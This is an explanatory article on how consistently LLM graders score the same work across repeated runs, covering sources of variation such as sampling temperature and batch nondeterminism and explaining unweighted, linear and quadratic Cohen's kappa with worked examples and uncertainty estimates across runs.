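# Run-to-run consistency of LLM graders, measured with weighted Cohen's kappa

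## Why the same grader can give the same work different scores

Run-to-run consistency is the extent to which a large language model (LLM) gives the same scores when it grades the same work again. Teachers have begun to use LLMs to mark homework and exams, and AI researchers use them to score the output of other models. If a second pass produces different scores, part of each score is due to chance. A common way to measure consistency is to grade everything at least twice and compare each pair of score sets with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Weighted kappa also accounts for how far apart two scores are.

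An LLM grader is a language model prompted to score submissions against a rubric, which is a written list of what earns or loses points. A submission is one piece of work, such as an essay, an exam answer or a model's response to a question. When the submissions come from other models, researchers usually call the grader an LLM judge. A run is one complete pass over all the submissions with the same model, prompt and settings. Two runs compared submission by submission make a run pair.

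The differences between runs can be large enough for students to notice. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) had four OpenAI models grade the homework of 23 machine-learning students five times each. With gpt-4.1, 15 students got the same total in all five runs, and no student's total varied by more than one point. With gpt-5, only three students got the same total every time, and one student's total varied by five points.

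### Where the variation comes from

An LLM writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens more strongly, and at 0 the software always takes the likeliest one (greedy decoding). Suppose a grader is about to write its score, with a probability of 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 3. At temperature 1, two runs of the same grader will give that submission the same score only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

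Raising the temperature alone can make a grader less consistent. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Xue and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score each student response five times. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement across several runs (1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), was 0.985 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1. The prompt also matters. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* covers repeated LLM ratings of suicide risk in 100 transcripts from a German youth helpline, with agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is also perfect. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, agreement on low risk fell from 0.97 at temperature 0 to 0.61 at temperature 1. With prompts that contained worked examples, agreement on very high risk fell only to 0.80.

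Hajizada and colleagues also attribute the gap they found to temperature, since gpt-4.1 accepts a temperature of 0 and the gpt-5 models they used have a minimum of 1. Their comparison changes the model along with the temperature, so it can't separate the two effects. The minimum does show that users can't always turn sampling off. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists sampling parameters among the settings that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer has.

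Even temperature 0, where it is available, doesn't guarantee identical output. Computers round numbers after each addition, so (a + b) + c can come out slightly different from a + (b + c). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains how this affects the output users get. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The order of the additions depends on the batch size, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. Usually this has no effect on the output, but if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

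He tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. He then replaced the routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The altered software was slower: in a separate test, its best version took 42 seconds on a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another program for serving models.

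Users sometimes try to fix the problem by setting a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeat. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a seed controls sampling but doesn't remove the numerical differences. A repeatable score can also be atypical, because the seed may reproduce an unlucky draw every time. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) call this "fixed randomness" in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*

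Near-ties between possible next tokens are easy to find in practice. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding on different types and numbers of graphics processors and with different batch sizes. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but in another configuration "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's token choices on text processed alone and in a batch of 32. In a common 16-bit number format, 320 of 32,640 choices changed, about 1%. An answer contains many tokens, so even a low rate per token can change many answers. Before the researchers retrained the model to make such changes rarer, 53.8% of its answers to a set of school mathematics problems differed somewhere.

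None of these experiments measured grades, and a changed word in a grader's comments may not change the score. But Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty list LLM judges among the uses in which people wrongly assume that greedy decoding is repeatable. Graders that reason at length before scoring are probably more affected, because Yuan and colleagues found the largest differences in models that write long chains of reasoning.

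LLM grades can vary a good deal even at temperature 0. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models grade 180 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course three times each. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between submissions. For Grok-4.1-Fast, the lowest ICC between two runs was 0.67, which is moderate on the scale they used. GPT-oss-120b was rated poor, which means an ICC under 0.50. They did not identify the cause, and some outputs were truncated or missing.

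A grader's score can also depend on other students' work. If a teacher grades a whole class in one chat, the earlier submissions and grades stay in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested this with Grok on 50 of the reports, grading them separately, then in one conversation in alphabetical order of file name, then in another in reverse order. Grades in both conversations shifted significantly from those given separately. Reversing the order caused no significant overall shift, but students' relative positions changed, and the ICC between the two orders was only 0.532. Each set of grades was an average of three runs, which should have smoothed out much of the sampling noise, so the order itself probably matters.

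A user may not know that submissions share a prompt. When AlGhamdi told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to grade sixty exam papers, the program automatically split the job among ten copies of the model, and each copy graded a batch of five or six students.

The last source of variation is the provider, who can change or withdraw the model. OpenAI offers dated snapshots such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, along with names ending in "-latest" that aren't tied to a dated version. It announced that one of the latter, gpt-5.2-chat-latest, would shut down on 10 August 2026. Anyone who graded with it that spring would need a different model to repeat the run in autumn.

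### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

An LLM grader's scores can be compared with scores from another run of the same grader, a run of the same grader months later, a different model, or human graders. Papers use terms like "reliability" or "consistency" for all four comparisons, but good agreement in one is weak evidence about the others.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports agreement both within and between LLM judges. Four judges rated the same conversations about suicide risk, five times each. Each judge agreed closely with itself across the five runs, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.92 and 0.98. Across the four judges, with one run from each, alpha was 0.78. Repeated runs of a single judge would not have shown that other judges rated the conversations differently.

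Run-to-run variation also affects comparisons between models. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three LLM judges pick the best of five answers to each question and repeated this 100 times, changing only the seed. Agreement among the judges ranged from 0.167 to 1.000 across repetitions, though half of the values lay between 0.395 and 0.469. A single run from each model can therefore be misleading about how well the models agree.

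A grader, whether human or LLM, can repeat its own mistakes perfectly. AlGhamdi therefore estimates agreement with a human expert separately from consistency between runs, using a different set of exam papers for each. Validity, meaning whether the scores measure what they should, is a separate question from both.

Back-to-back runs can test only the first of the four comparisons, and only partly. They capture sampling noise and any numerical differences that arise during the runs. Runs started minutes apart may meet similar server loads and therefore understate the numerical differences. If both runs put the same submissions into the prompt in the same order, any effect of that order will be the same in both, so comparing them won't reveal it. A gap of a week, as in AlGhamdi's second grading session (ICC 0.96 on 15 papers), covers more varied conditions but still can't show how a later model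 update will affect scores.

An early study, *Is GPT-4 a reliable rater?* (Hackl, Müller and colleagues, 2023), compared ratings over both short and long gaps. GPT-4 rated 108 answers to macroeconomics questions at temperature 0, giving each answer one to five stars for content and one to five for style. Ten rounds of rating between April and June 2023 had an ICC of 0.999. The ICC between the average of those rounds and one more round in July was 0.944, and the researchers suggested that the model might have drifted, perhaps through internal updates.

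These figures, usually quoted as 0.94 to 0.99, describe the reliability of averaged ratings, which is higher than that of a single rating. The test statistics in the paper imply about 0.99 for a single round in spring and about 0.89 for the comparison with July. The ICC was also raised by the wide range of answers, which made them easy to tell apart. Subject experts wrote them for the test, and they ranged from a copy of the model solution to nonsense and strings of symbols.

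Later studies have found a much wider range. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a single-run ICC of 0.991, based on four runs, while Zhou and colleagues got a result below 0.50 from GPT-oss-120b.

### From exact agreement to Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to compare two runs is exact agreement, the share of submissions that get the same score in both. It is easy to understand and measures something students care about. However, it is hard to compare between studies because it depends on how fine the scale is and how many runs have to match. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, two runs gave a student the same total out of 40 in 67.5% of comparisons. Hajizada and colleagues report a similar figure for gpt-4.1, 65.2%, but they require five runs to match, which is a harder test.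 *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) reports only 12% exact agreement across three scores, although the scores were less than four percentage points apart on average.

Exact agreement also gives credit for luck. Take 100 submissions that a grader marks pass or fail in two runs (the numbers are invented):

| | Run 2: pass | Run 2: fail | Total |
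|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: pass | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Run 1: fail | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The runs agree on 55 + 25 = 80 submissions, so exact agreement is 80%. Run 1 passed 60% of the submissions and run 2 passed 70%. If each run had assigned its passes at random, we would expect both to pass 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of the submissions and both to fail 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%, so they would agree on 54% by chance.

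Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960, in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*. His kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed exact agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. The chance term comes from the marginal distributions, that is, from how often each run uses each score, whichever submissions get it. Here κ = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.26 / 0.46, or about 0.57. The two runs covered 57% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means that they agree on everything, 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would have it, and a negative value means that they agree less often than that.

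In this formula, "chance" agreement is the agreement expected if each run's passes and fails were assigned to submissions at random, with their totals unchanged. If nearly every submission gets the same score, chance agreement is close to 1, and kappa can be low even when the runs rarely differ.

With pass/fail grading, two runs can disagree in only one way. On a scale from 1 to 5, disagreements vary in size, but Cohen's original kappa treats them all alike. A submission that gets a 4 and then a 5 counts against the grader as much as one that gets a 1 and then a 5. Weighted kappa fixes this by giving larger disagreements more weight.

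## Comparing two runs step by step with linear weights

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended his coefficient to give partial credit for near misses. He let the researcher decide how much credit to give, and two schemes are now standard. Linear weights penalize a disagreement in proportion to the number of scale steps between the two scores, and quadratic weights in proportion to the square of that number. People often call kappa with quadratic weights QWK, for quadratically weighted kappa. Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, credits the linear scheme to a 1971 paper by Cicchetti and Allison on scoring sleep recordings, and the quadratic one to Fleiss and Cohen in 1973.

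### A worked example

Suppose an LLM grader scores 20 submissions twice on a scale from 0 to 3. In run A, it gives a 0 to four submissions, a 1 to six, a 2 to six and a 3 to four. In run B, it gives the same scores except that one submission moves from 1 to 2 and another from 2 to 1.

| | Run B: 0 | Run B: 1 | Run B: 2 | Run B: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
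| Run A: 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Run A: 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Run A: 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 20 |

The diagonal holds the 18 submissions that got the same score twice, so exact agreement is 90%. The two disagreements cancel out, so both runs have the same marginal distribution of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.26, and unweighted kappa is (0.90 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.865.

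For the linear version, each submission earns a credit of

w = 1 − |i − j| / (k − 1)

where i and j are its two scores and k is the number of possible scores. Here k is 4, so a submission earns full credit for the same score twice, 2/3 for a difference of one step, 1/3 for two steps and nothing for three. Weighted kappa has the same form as before, with average credit in place of exact agreement:

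κ_w = (O − E) / (1 − E)

O is the average credit the submissions earned, which is (18 × 1 + 2 × 2/3) / 20 = 0.967. E is the average credit expected by chance.

There is an easier way to do the sum. Average credit is just 1 minus the average distance between the two scores, divided by k − 1. Call the observed average distance d_o and the one expected by chance d_e. Then O − E equals (d_e − d_o) / (k − 1), and 1 − E equals d_e / (k − 1). The k − 1 cancels, which leaves

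κ_w = 1 − d_o / d_e

Two of the 20 submissions moved by one step each, so the average observed distance is d_o = 2/20 = 0.10 steps. The chance distance is the average over all 400 pairs of a score from run A with a score from run B. The scores are equal in 26% of these pairs, one step apart in 42%, two steps apart in 24% and three steps apart in 8%. So d_e = 0.42 × 1 + 0.24 × 2 + 0.08 × 3 = 1.14 steps, and linear kappa is 1 − 0.10 / 1.14 = 0.912.

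The same formula gives the other two coefficients. Quadratic kappa squares the distances before averaging them. The observed figure is still 0.10, because the two runs never differ by more than 1, but the chance figure rises to 0.42 × 1 + 0.24 × 4 + 0.08 × 9 = 2.10, and kappa is 0.952. Unweighted kappa counts every disagreement as a distance of 1, which gives 1 − 0.10 / 0.74 = 0.865 again.

Some software numbers only the scores that occur in the data. If neither run gave any submission a 1, such a program would treat 0 and 2 as neighbours and understate the disagreement between them. To avoid this, the user has to supply the full list of possible scores.

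### Small slips and large errors

Run E matches run A except that one submission falls from 3 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 3. These two mistakes are much worse than those in run B, but exact agreement is still 90%, the totals are still the same, and unweighted kappa is still 0.865. The average distance triples to 0.30, so linear kappa falls to 1 − 0.30 / 1.14 = 0.737. The average squared distance is now (9 + 9) / 20 = 0.90, so quadratic kappa falls much further, to 0.571.

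Run D in the table below reaches the same linear kappa in a very different way, with six disagreements of one step each.

| | A and B | A and D | A and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | two of one step | six of one step | two of three steps |
| Exact agreement | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Average distance | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.865 |
| Linear kappa | 0.912 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
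| Quadratic kappa | 0.952 | 0.857 | 0.571 |

Whether D or E is the more consistent grader depends on the weights. E has the higher unweighted kappa because fewer students get a different score. D has the higher quadratic kappa because nobody's score changes by much. Their linear kappas are equal. Linear weights penalise one three-step change as much as three one-step changes, and quadratic weights penalise it as much as nine. No calculation can settle which weighting is right, because that depends on what the scores are for. A teacher who has to explain to a student how a 3 became a 0 may well prefer quadratic weights.

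Quadratic weights usually produce a higher kappa than linear weights, but the table also shows an exception. In *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa*, Warrens (2012) shows that the title's claim holds for tables in which no disagreement exceeds one step. When Warrens later compared the two on 20 published tables, quadratic kappa was higher in 19.

Quadratic kappa can fall below linear kappa when some disagreements are large. It is higher than linear kappa when the observed ratio of squared distance to plain distance is lower than the ratio expected by chance, which in the example is 2.10 / 1.14, or about 1.84. If all the disagreements are of one step, the observed ratio is 1 and quadratic kappa is higher. If they are all of two steps, the ratio is 2 and quadratic kappa is slightly lower. For example, moving one submission from 0 to 2 and another from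 2 to 0 gives a linear kappa of 0.825 and a quadratic kappa of 0.810. A quadratic kappa below the linear one is therefore a sign that some submissions' scores are changing by a lot between runs.

### What linear weights count

In *A note on the linearly weighted kappa coefficient for ordinal scales* (2009), Vanbelle and Albert answered the common complaint that kappa's weights are arbitrary, for the case of linear weights. They showed that using linear weights amounts to building kappa from 2×2 tables, one for each cut-point where the scale can be divided into low and high scores. A scale from 0 to 3 has three cut-points, between 0 and 1, between 1 and 2, and between 2 and 3. Each cut turns the 4×4 table into a 2×2 table like the one for pass and fail.

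With linear weights, the distance between grades i and j is |i − j|, which is also the number of cut-points between them. A submission graded 0 in one run and 3 in the other crosses all three cuts, and one graded 1 and then 2 crosses one. The average distance between two runs is therefore the sum, over the three cuts, of the share of submissions that the runs put on opposite sides. The distance expected by chance splits up in the same way, so linear kappa is a weighted mean of the ordinary kappas at the cuts, as Warrens (2011) explains in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*. Each cut's weight is the disagreement expected there by chance, which is the denominator of that cut's kappa.

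| Cut | Weight | Kappa, A and B | Kappa, A and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 1–3 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0–1 against 2–3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0–2 against 3 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Linear kappa | | 0.912 | 0.737 |

At the middle cut, runs A and B each put ten submissions below and ten above, so chance agreement is 0.50. The runs agree on 18 of the 20, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. The two disagreements don't cross either of the other cuts, so kappa is 1 at both. The weighted mean of the three kappas is (0.32 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.32 × 1) / 1.14 = 0.912, where 1.14 is the sum of the weights and equals the chance distance from before.

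The breakdown is also useful for checking pass/fail decisions. If the pass mark is 2, runs B and E each change the result of two students. If the pass mark is 1, run E still changes two results, but run B changes none. Someone who uses the scores only to decide who passes needs only the kappa for the cut at the pass mark.

A single weighted figure can also hide a weak spot. The 2011 paper by Warrens uses an older data set in which two pathologists sorted 118 slides of cervical tissue into five ordered categories, from negative to invasive carcinoma. Linear kappa was 0.649, and kappa at the four cuts was 0.781, 0.664, 0.459 and 0.655. The lowest value is for the cut between carcinoma in situ, which hasn't spread into the surrounding tissue, and carcinoma that has begun to spread. One pathologist put 28 slides on the invasive side of that cut and the other put only 10. A patient would arguably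 most want them to agree there, but that cut has a weight of only 0.282, compared with 0.480 for the cut below it, because linear kappa gives the most weight to cuts that divide the cases evenly.

The cut-point argument is a good reason to prefer linear weights on an ordinal scale, where the steps may not be equal. It counts how many dividing lines a score has crossed, which replaces the claim that a 3 is as far from a 2 as a 2 is from a 1. But I don't think it removes the assumption of equal steps.

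Linear weights still give every step between adjacent scores the same penalty, even though the steps in a rubric can easily differ in size. If a 1 means "attempted" and a 2 means "essentially correct", the step between them is larger than the step from 2 to 3.

Cohen's formula allows for this, since the researcher can set any weights. Suppose the middle cut is the pass mark and crossing it should count double. The chance distance becomes 0.32 + 2 × 0.50 + 0.32 = 1.64. For A and B, the observed distance becomes 0.20, and kappa drops from 0.912 to 0.878. For A and E, it becomes 0.40, and kappa rises from 0.737 to 0.756. The changes are modest here, and custom weights make kappa impossible to compare with other researchers' values. Linear weights are a sensible default when there is no clear reason to treat one step as larger than another.

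### The case for quadratic weights

Quadratic weights can also be justified, because Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that quadratic kappa is almost the same as an intraclass correlation (ICC).

The algebra is short. Let m_A and m_B be the mean scores of two runs, s_A² and s_B² their variances, and s_AB their covariance, which measures how far the scores rise and fall together. The average squared distance between the runs is s_A² + s_B² − 2s_AB + (m_A − m_B)². Dealing the scores out at random removes the covariance and leaves everything else in place. Putting both into 1 − observed / expected gives

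κ_q = 2s_AB / (s_A² + s_B² + (m_A − m_B)²)

Runs A and B both have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.05, and their covariance is 1.00, so κ_q = 2.00 / 2.10 = 0.952, as before. When two runs have the same mean and variance, the formula reduces to the ordinary correlation between them. The matching version of the ICC, which counts a shift in the average score as error, is 0.955 for these 20 submissions. The gap between it and κ_q closes as the number of submissions grows.

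A kappa needs quadratic weights to be comparable with an ICC, such as the 0.67 that Zhou and colleagues found between two runs of Grok. The choice of ICC also matters, because some ICCs ignore differences between the raters' averages. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two observers who rated one teacher on 35 items, with four possible ratings. The first observer rated eight items one step higher than the second did, and they agreed on the rest. Unweighted kappa was 0.61, linear 0.68 and quadratic 0.77. An ICC that ignores differences between the observers' averages was 0.81, and the ordinary correlation was 0.83.

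The ICC connection is an advantage only if the scores behave like quantities. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, makes the usual distinction, using shares of variance for raters who return numbers and coefficients like Cohen's kappa for raters who return categories. A rubric score from 0 to 3 falls between the two, because it is written as a number but each value stands for a description in the rubric.

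Warrens's *Some paradoxical results* shows how quadratic kappa can fail as a measure of agreement. It compares three tables for a three-category scale. The tables differ only in the number of cases that both raters put in the middle category.

| Agreements on the middle category | Cases in all | Exact agreement | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 44.8% | 0.344 | 0.500 |
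| 21 | 50 | 68.0% | 0.477 | 0.500 |
| 71 | 100 | 84.0% | 0.541 | 0.500 |

Exact agreement nearly doubles, but quadratic kappa doesn't change. Warrens proves that quadratic kappa behaves this way whenever the number of categories is odd and one rater's marginal distribution is symmetrical, with the lowest category as common as the highest, the second-lowest as common as the second-highest, and so on. Then the squared distance expected by chance depends only on how far each rater's scores lie from the middle. A case that both raters put in the middle category adds nothing to the total squared distance, expected or observed. Extra cases of this kind shrink both averages by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. This result doesn't apply to the 0-to-3 scale, which has an even number of scores, but it can apply to the popular 1-to-5 scale.

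Warrens concludes that anyone who reports a single index for an ordinal scale should use linear weights. The result is less of a problem if one wants an ICC. When 71 middling submissions all get the same middling score, they provide little evidence of whether a grader can tell good work from bad, so a measure of that ability can reasonably ignore them. But they are useful evidence of whether a student's score would stay the same in a second run. Run-to-run consistency is mostly about that, so linear kappa is the better choice for measuring it, preferably reported with exact agreement. Quadratic kappa is worth adding when large jumps in score would do serious harm, or for comparison with published ICCs.

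### Scales with more or fewer steps

Kappa also depends on the number of categories in the scale. *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories* (Brenner and Kliebsch, 1996) reports that quadratic kappa should be expected to rise with the number of categories in a wide range of conditions, while linear kappa appears less sensitive.

A table in the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives a real example. A general practitioner and a health visitor each rated 366 people as poor, fair, good or excellent. Unweighted kappa was 0.13 with these four categories and 0.31 after merging them into two, poor or fair against good or excellent. Weighted kappa for the four categories, calculated from the same table, is 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. With two categories, all three coefficients are equal because there is only one possible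 size of disagreement. Going from two categories to four, with the same underlying ratings, therefore lowers unweighted kappa by 0.18 and linear kappa by 0.08, but raises quadratic kappa by 0.04.

In this table quadratic kappa changes least, so linear weights don't guarantee stability in any one data set. *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average* (Warrens, 2011) extends the cut-point result for linear kappa from 2×2 tables to merged tables of any size. For example, there are six ways to merge neighbours among the pathologists' five categories to leave three. Linear kappa for the six merged tables ranges from 0.499 to 0.759, but the weighted mean is exactly the original 0.649. Merging can therefore raise or lower linear kappa, depending on which categories one merges, but it has no systematic effect in either direction after weighting. Quadratic kappa lacks this property.

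Comparisons between studies are harder, because studies with different scales usually also differ in their rubrics and in how the graders use the scores. Suppose a grader uses every score equally often in both runs, and the runs differ by one step on 30% of submissions and agree on the rest. On a four-point scale, its linear kappa is 0.76 and its quadratic kappa is 0.88. On a ten-point scale, they are 0.91 and 0.98. The higher values are reasonable, since one step out of ten is a smaller error than one step out of four, but a kappa from a grader that marks out of 10 can't be compared directly with one from a grader that marks out of 3.

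### Labels for kappa values

Papers often label kappa values using the scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, agreement is poor below 0, slight from 0 to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that.

Landis and Koch offered these as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and did not argue that 0.61 is good enough for a diagnosis or a grade.

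The labels also have the same cutoffs whatever the weights. Runs A and E show "almost perfect" agreement by unweighted kappa (0.865), "substantial" agreement by linear kappa (0.737) and "moderate" agreement by quadratic kappa (0.571). Runs A and D get the same labels in reverse order. The problem is milder in the neurologists' data. For the 149 patients from Winnipeg, the published table gives an unweighted kappa of 0.21, a linear kappa of 0.38 and a quadratic kappa of 0.52, so the agreement is fair or moderate depending on the weights.

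A researcher who computes all three and reports the highest can raise the agreement label by a level or two without changing the grader. Published guidance does little to prevent this. *A New Interpretation of the Weighted Kappa Coefficients* points out that the guidelines for reporting agreement studies recommend kappa-type coefficients for ordinal scales but don't cover how to choose the weights. The simplest safeguard is to choose the weights before running the grader and publish the full table of scores for each pair of runs, so that readers can calculate any version of kappa.

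## From two runs to several: the mean and spread of kappa across pairs

Two runs give a single kappa, which can't show whether a third run would have agreed equally well. Researchers who run a grader more than twice usually calculate kappa for every pair of runs and report the mean, often with a standard deviation. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs among m runs, so three runs make three pairs, four make six and five make ten.

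### Four runs of one grader

Suppose the grader in the worked example scores its 20 submissions four times. Runs A and B are the same as before. Run C matches A except that one submission moves from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0. Run D is harsher, matching A except that two submissions drop from 1 to 0, two from 2 to 1 and two from 3 to 2. Runs B, C and D each differ from A on different submissions.

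The distance expected by chance happens to be 1.14 steps for every pair, so linear kappa depends only on how many submissions got different scores. Runs B and C differ on four submissions, the two that B changed and the two that C changed. The average distance across all 20 submissions is therefore 4/20 = 0.20 steps, so kappa is 1 − 0.20 / 1.14 = 0.825.

| | A | B | C | D | Average with the other three |
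|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | – | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.737 | 0.854 |
| Run B | 0.912 | – | 0.825 | 0.649 | 0.795 |
| Run C | 0.912 | 0.825 | – | 0.649 | 0.795 |
| Run D | 0.737 | 0.649 | 0.649 | – | 0.678 |

The mean of the six kappas is 0.781 and their standard deviation is 0.121. For the three pairs among runs A, B and C, the mean is 0.883 and the standard deviation is 0.051. Reporting only "0.781 ± 0.121" would show that some pairs agree better than others, but not that all the low values come from pairs that include the same run.

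In the last column of the table, run D's average kappa with the other runs is 0.678, well below the rest. Run A has the highest average kappa because it is the only run that never departs from the majority, but this doesn't make its scores more correct. Kappa also can't show how run D differs. The average scores show that it grades lower, with an average of 1.2 compared with 1.5 in runs A, B and C.

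If the researcher had stopped at three runs, the mean pairwise kappa would have depended on which three. It is 0.883 for A, B and C, 0.766 for A, B and D, 0.766 for A, C and D, and 0.708 for B, C and D. On Landis and Koch's scale, the first mean is "almost perfect" and the other three are "substantial".

Some studies instead report unanimity, the share of submissions that get the same score in every run. It is 80% for A, B and C, and 50% when D is added. Unanimity can only fall or stay level as runs are added, so it isn't comparable between a study with three runs and one with five. Mean kappa doesn't systematically rise or fall with the number of runs. But students might well ask whether their score depended on the run, and unanimity shows that it did for half of the submissions here.

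### Six pairs are not six measurements

The six kappas come from only four runs, and each run affects three of them. If run D had been more typical, its three kappas in the table would all have been higher.

The pairs also constrain each other, because the distance in scale steps between B and C can't exceed the distance from B to A plus the distance from A to C. As long as the chance distance stays at 1.14, kappas of 0.912 for AB and AC mean that the kappa for BC can't be lower than 0.825, which is its actual value.

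This matters for judging how precise the mean is. The standard deviation across pairs describes how much the pairs in hand differ, while the standard error describes how much the mean would vary if one repeated the whole exercise. For independent measurements, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of measurements, which here would give 0.121 / √6 = 0.049.

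That figure is too small. Run A differs from the majority score on no submissions, B and C on two each, and D on six. Since no two runs differ from it on the same submission, the number of disagreements in any pair is the sum of the two runs' counts. B and D, for instance, disagree on 2 + 6 = 8 submissions. The six kappas therefore contain only four pieces of information, the counts 0, 2, 2 and 6. Their standard deviation is 2.52, so the standard error of their mean is 2.52 / √4 = 1.26 submissions. Each pair involves two runs, which doubles this to 2.52 disagreements out of 20, or 0.126 steps per submission. Dividing by 1.14 gives a standard error of 0.110 for mean kappa, more than twice the naive figure.

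When kappas add up in this way, the naive method understates the standard error by a factor of √(m + 1), which is 2 for three runs, 2.2 for four and 3.3 for ten. The factor grows because the number of pairs increases much faster than the number of runs. Real data don't fit this pattern exactly, since runs often disagree about the same borderline submissions, but the pairs still share runs.

Even 0.110 is a rough estimate, because it comes from only four runs. The usual 95% interval for a mean of four values extends 3.18 standard errors either way, which here is from 0.43 to above 1, kappa's maximum. Four runs are enough to notice that one is odd, but too few to estimate reliably how often odd runs occur.

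The spread is even less informative with fewer runs. Two runs give only one kappa, so a "±" in a two-run study must describe the spread across something else, such as questions or models. Three runs give three kappas. Even if these were independent draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. For runs A, B and C, the estimate is 0.051, so the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.32. A small standard deviation across three pairs is therefore weak evidence that the runs are alike.

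### Too few submissions, or a run that really differs

With few submissions, kappas can differ between pairs even if every run is equally noisy. Suppose two runs have a 10% chance of differing by one step on any submission. Over many submissions, their average distance is 0.10 and their linear kappa is 0.912. In a set of 20 submissions, they will agree on every one 12% of the time, giving a kappa of 1, and disagree on four or more 13% of the time, giving a kappa of 0.825 or less.

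With the chance distance held at 1.14, the standard deviation of kappa from this source is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20) / 1.14, or about 0.059, for 20 submissions and 0.019 for 200.

The difference between AB (0.912) and BC (0.825) could therefore easily be due to chance. Run D is harder to attribute to chance, because at a 10% disagreement rate, six or more disagreements in 20 submissions would occur only about 1% of the time, and all six of D's changes lower the grade. But the most extreme of several runs will always look somewhat unusual, so it would be worth grading more submissions before concluding that the grader is sometimes harsher.

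Extra runs can't fully make up for a lack of submissions. Suppose that four in every five submissions are clear-cut and always get the same score, while the fifth is borderline and equally likely to get either of two adjacent scores on each run. Two runs will again disagree on 10% of submissions. Unlimited runs would show exactly which of the 20 submissions are borderline, but the 20 might happen to include two or seven borderline cases instead of four. This alone leaves a standard error of 0.039. Two runs over 45 submissions, or 90 gradings in all, would give the same standard error. So a researcher who wants a precise mean should usually add submissions first. Adding runs is more useful for finding out whether the runs themselves differ.

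### Resampling submissions and leaving out runs

The bootstrap is the usual way to measure the uncertainty from submissions. A program draws 20 submissions at random from the original 20, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates all six kappas and their mean. It repeats the draw and the calculation several thousand times, and the range spanned by the middle 95% of the means is the 95% confidence interval.

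The program has to keep each submission's scores from all four runs together when it resamples. If it resampled each pair of runs separately, it would treat the six kappas as independent and repeat the mistake described above. For the four runs in the example, the resampled means have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the interval runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.89.

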